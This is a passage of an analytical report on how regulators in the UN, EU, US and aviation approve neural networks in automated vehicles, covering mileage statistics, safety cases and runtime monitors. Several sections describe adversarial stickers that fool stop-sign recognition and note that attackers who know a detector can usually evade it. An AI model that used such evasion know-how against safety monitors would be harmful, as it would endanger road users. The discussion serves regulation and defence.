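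Regulators are already discussing opacity for the next round of rules. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan raised concerns that when a single AI model handles the whole driving task, its decisions are hard to reproduce and to investigate after a crash, and suggested considering specific requirements for such systems. The Netherlands instead proposed an audited "AI management system" that would avoid the need for AI test procedures for individual products and new approvals for updated models.

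### The European Union and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track and road tests, checks on simulation tools and reporting after sale. The 2022 text also suggested an acceptable risk of one death per ten million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

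The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address. But it largely exempts vehicles covered by the type-approval laws, and instead requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues correctly list the Act among the frameworks that cover robustness, but this doesn't mean that a carmaker has to meet its robustness requirement today. Even where the Act applies directly, it doesn't require a mathematical proof.

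### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no authority approves the vehicles before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that NHTSA's standards were largely written for human drivers.

A June 2026 proposal on brakes shows how little the standards cover perception. The law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), explains that the proposal would require driverless cars to meet the same stopping distances as other cars. NHTSA considers whether a car brakes at the right moment to be a separate question about the automated driving system. The agency also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for such vehicles that month. The United States voted for the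 new UN rules, but they have no legal force there until NHTSA turns them into American rules.

In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says any resulting standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. A certified budget of 8/255 per colour value is objective, but it would probably not be practicable, because verifiers can't handle networks of this size. It would probably not meet a need for safety either, because it doesn't describe anything that happens on a road.

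The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require a safety case instead of a proof. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026) reports that a House committee left the bill out of its transport package, though the package does include a safety-case requirement for autonomous trucks.

### Counting miles

The most intuitive substitute for a proof is a long record of safe driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long it would have to be. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a death rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without any death is

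(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−r × n)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be at most 5% for a fleet that is exactly as dangerous as they are:

e^(−r × n) = 0.05
n = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that cars meet the European figure of one death per ten million hours takes 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

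Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025. Even with no deaths in crashes involving its cars, that distance would only show a rate below about 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo had added about 31 million miles in the preceding three months, and at that pace it would reach 275 million around the end of 2026, or sooner if its fleet grew. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they give useful evidence earlier.

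The calculation assumes that the thing being tested stays the same. But operators update their software and move into new cities, so deciding how many of the old miles still count takes judgement. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes of automated driving systems between June and December 2025, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. The reports are more useful for finding particular defects. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up on reports about automated driving and driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

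### Why an attacker escapes the average

A fleet's death rate has two parts:

death rate = death rate without attacks + (attacks met per mile × chance of a death per attack)

If nobody attacks the cars during the test miles, the second part is zero, and we can't tell from those miles whether the chance of a death per attack is one in a million or one in two.

Suppose a particular pattern of marks makes a network misread a stop sign, and that pattern appears by accident on one sign in ten million. A fleet could drive for years without encountering it. But an attacker who finds the pattern by using a substitute network can put it on a stop sign at a busy junction the same day. The sign could then fool one car after another, because every car of that model runs the same network, whereas a sign that confuses one human driver may not confuse the next.

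Anyone can also endanger human drivers by taking down a stop sign, and few people do. This is a good reason to expect attacks to add little to the average death rate, but that expectation depends on how people behave, not on anything measured about the car.

Some statistical tests of networks also leave out attacks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an authority sets an acceptable failure probability and a program then estimates how often random disturbances make the network fail. On small aircraft networks, such estimates came within 1% of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But the scheme deliberately excludes attacks because it treats failures as random events.

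### Simulation, monitors and second sensors

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with small variations. Engineers can't simply add simulated miles to the 275 million, because they choose what happens in them. The value of those miles also depends on how closely the simulator matches reality, and even pictures that look alike can produce different steering, as Ghalan and colleagues found with fog. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the UN rules therefore require manufacturers to understand the limits of their simulation tools.

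A runtime monitor is a program that checks the network while the car is driving. It could raise an alarm if the network reports a speed limit on an eight-sided sign. But the detectors that Yun and colleagues tested rejected 5% of clean images, which would mean 90 false alarms a minute with a camera that takes 30 images a second. A car can't brake for each of them, so the monitor has to wait for several alarms in a row, which leaves the car less distance to stop. They also found that an attacker who knows the detector can usually evade it.

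Redundancy means having a second source of the same information. Suppose the camera network misses one stop sign in 1,000 and a digital map lacks one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the car misses one sign in a million. Under ISO 26262, engineers can use redundancy to meet an ASIL D goal with two sufficiently independent parts developed to ASIL B.

An attacker with a sticker can make the camera miss a chosen sign every time. The car then depends on the map alone and misses one such sign in 1,000. That is far worse than one in a million, but without the map the car would miss them all. A second camera running the same network would add almost nothing, because the sticker could fool both. Even different kinds of sensor may not be fully independent once software combines them. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' patterns also affected a model that combined stereo images with lidar.

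### What goes into a safety case

The safety case combines all this evidence into one argument. For the stop sign, the main claim might be that the car's risk of running it is acceptably low. Supporting claims, each backed by test results, would cover the network's error rate in the intended conditions, the accuracy of the map and the response of the monitor. A robustness certificate could support one of these claims, but a manufacturer can also make its case without one.

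How strict the rule is depends on what "acceptably low" means. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the "competent and careful human driver" as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. This is sensible where no single measure suits every vehicle. But two manufacturers could then meet the same rule with quite different levels of risk, and an authority has to be competent enough to notice a weak argument.

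### How aviation does it

Aviation sets stricter limits. Levy and Perl cite a maximum of one failure per billion hours for a critical function such as flight control. No manufacturer could demonstrate this by flying, since it would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation authorities instead accept an analysis of the whole aircraft, with backup systems for critical functions, and software developed under DO-178, a strict process that requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code. Neural networks are therefore difficult to certify under DO-178 for the same reason as under ISO 26262.

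Levy and Perl say no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its requirements specified. The requirements themselves were flawed because they allowed the software to push the nose down based on a single faulty sensor, so tracing every requirement perfectly to code would not have helped.

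The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to fill the gap for neural networks with a process it calls learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper, which covers systems that assist or work with a human, developers have to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and check that the trained network is stable and robust. They have to check the network again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because rounding can change its behaviour. EASA accepts that proofs could supply part of the evidence. In 2023 it studied this with Collins Aerospace, using a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last.

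This examines the inside of the network more closely than the UN vehicle rules seem to. It is also easier in aviation, where some networks take only a few numbers as input and authorities have so far considered mainly systems with a human in charge. A vehicle's vision network has to handle millions of pixels and whatever people put beside the road.

### Judging the vehicle as a whole

The best argument for system-level evidence is that a crash depends on much more than the network. Most of the stickers that fooled research models failed against production cars, and a test of the network alone would have missed the effect of sign memory. A car may also stop safely after misreading a sign because it detects the crossing traffic. Evidence from the whole vehicle includes these effects, and engineers can collect it for a network of any size without defining a stop sign in pixels.

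The evidence covers only the situations the vehicle has met, and people with an interest in approval choose many of them. When a car passes a test, engineers may not know whether the network read a sign correctly or another part of the system compensated for its error. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

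For ordinary errors, system-level evidence seems the better basis for approval, because no available certificate covers fog, worn signs or crossing traffic well. Applying the same approach to attacks would require tests in which skilled people with access to the weights try to fool the complete car with materials a real attacker could use. Failed attempts would not prove the car safe, but they would be far more informative than miles driven without an attacker. Authorities may not need new powers to ask for such tests. According to Sidley, the UN rules let them ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests when a manufacturer's claims need support.
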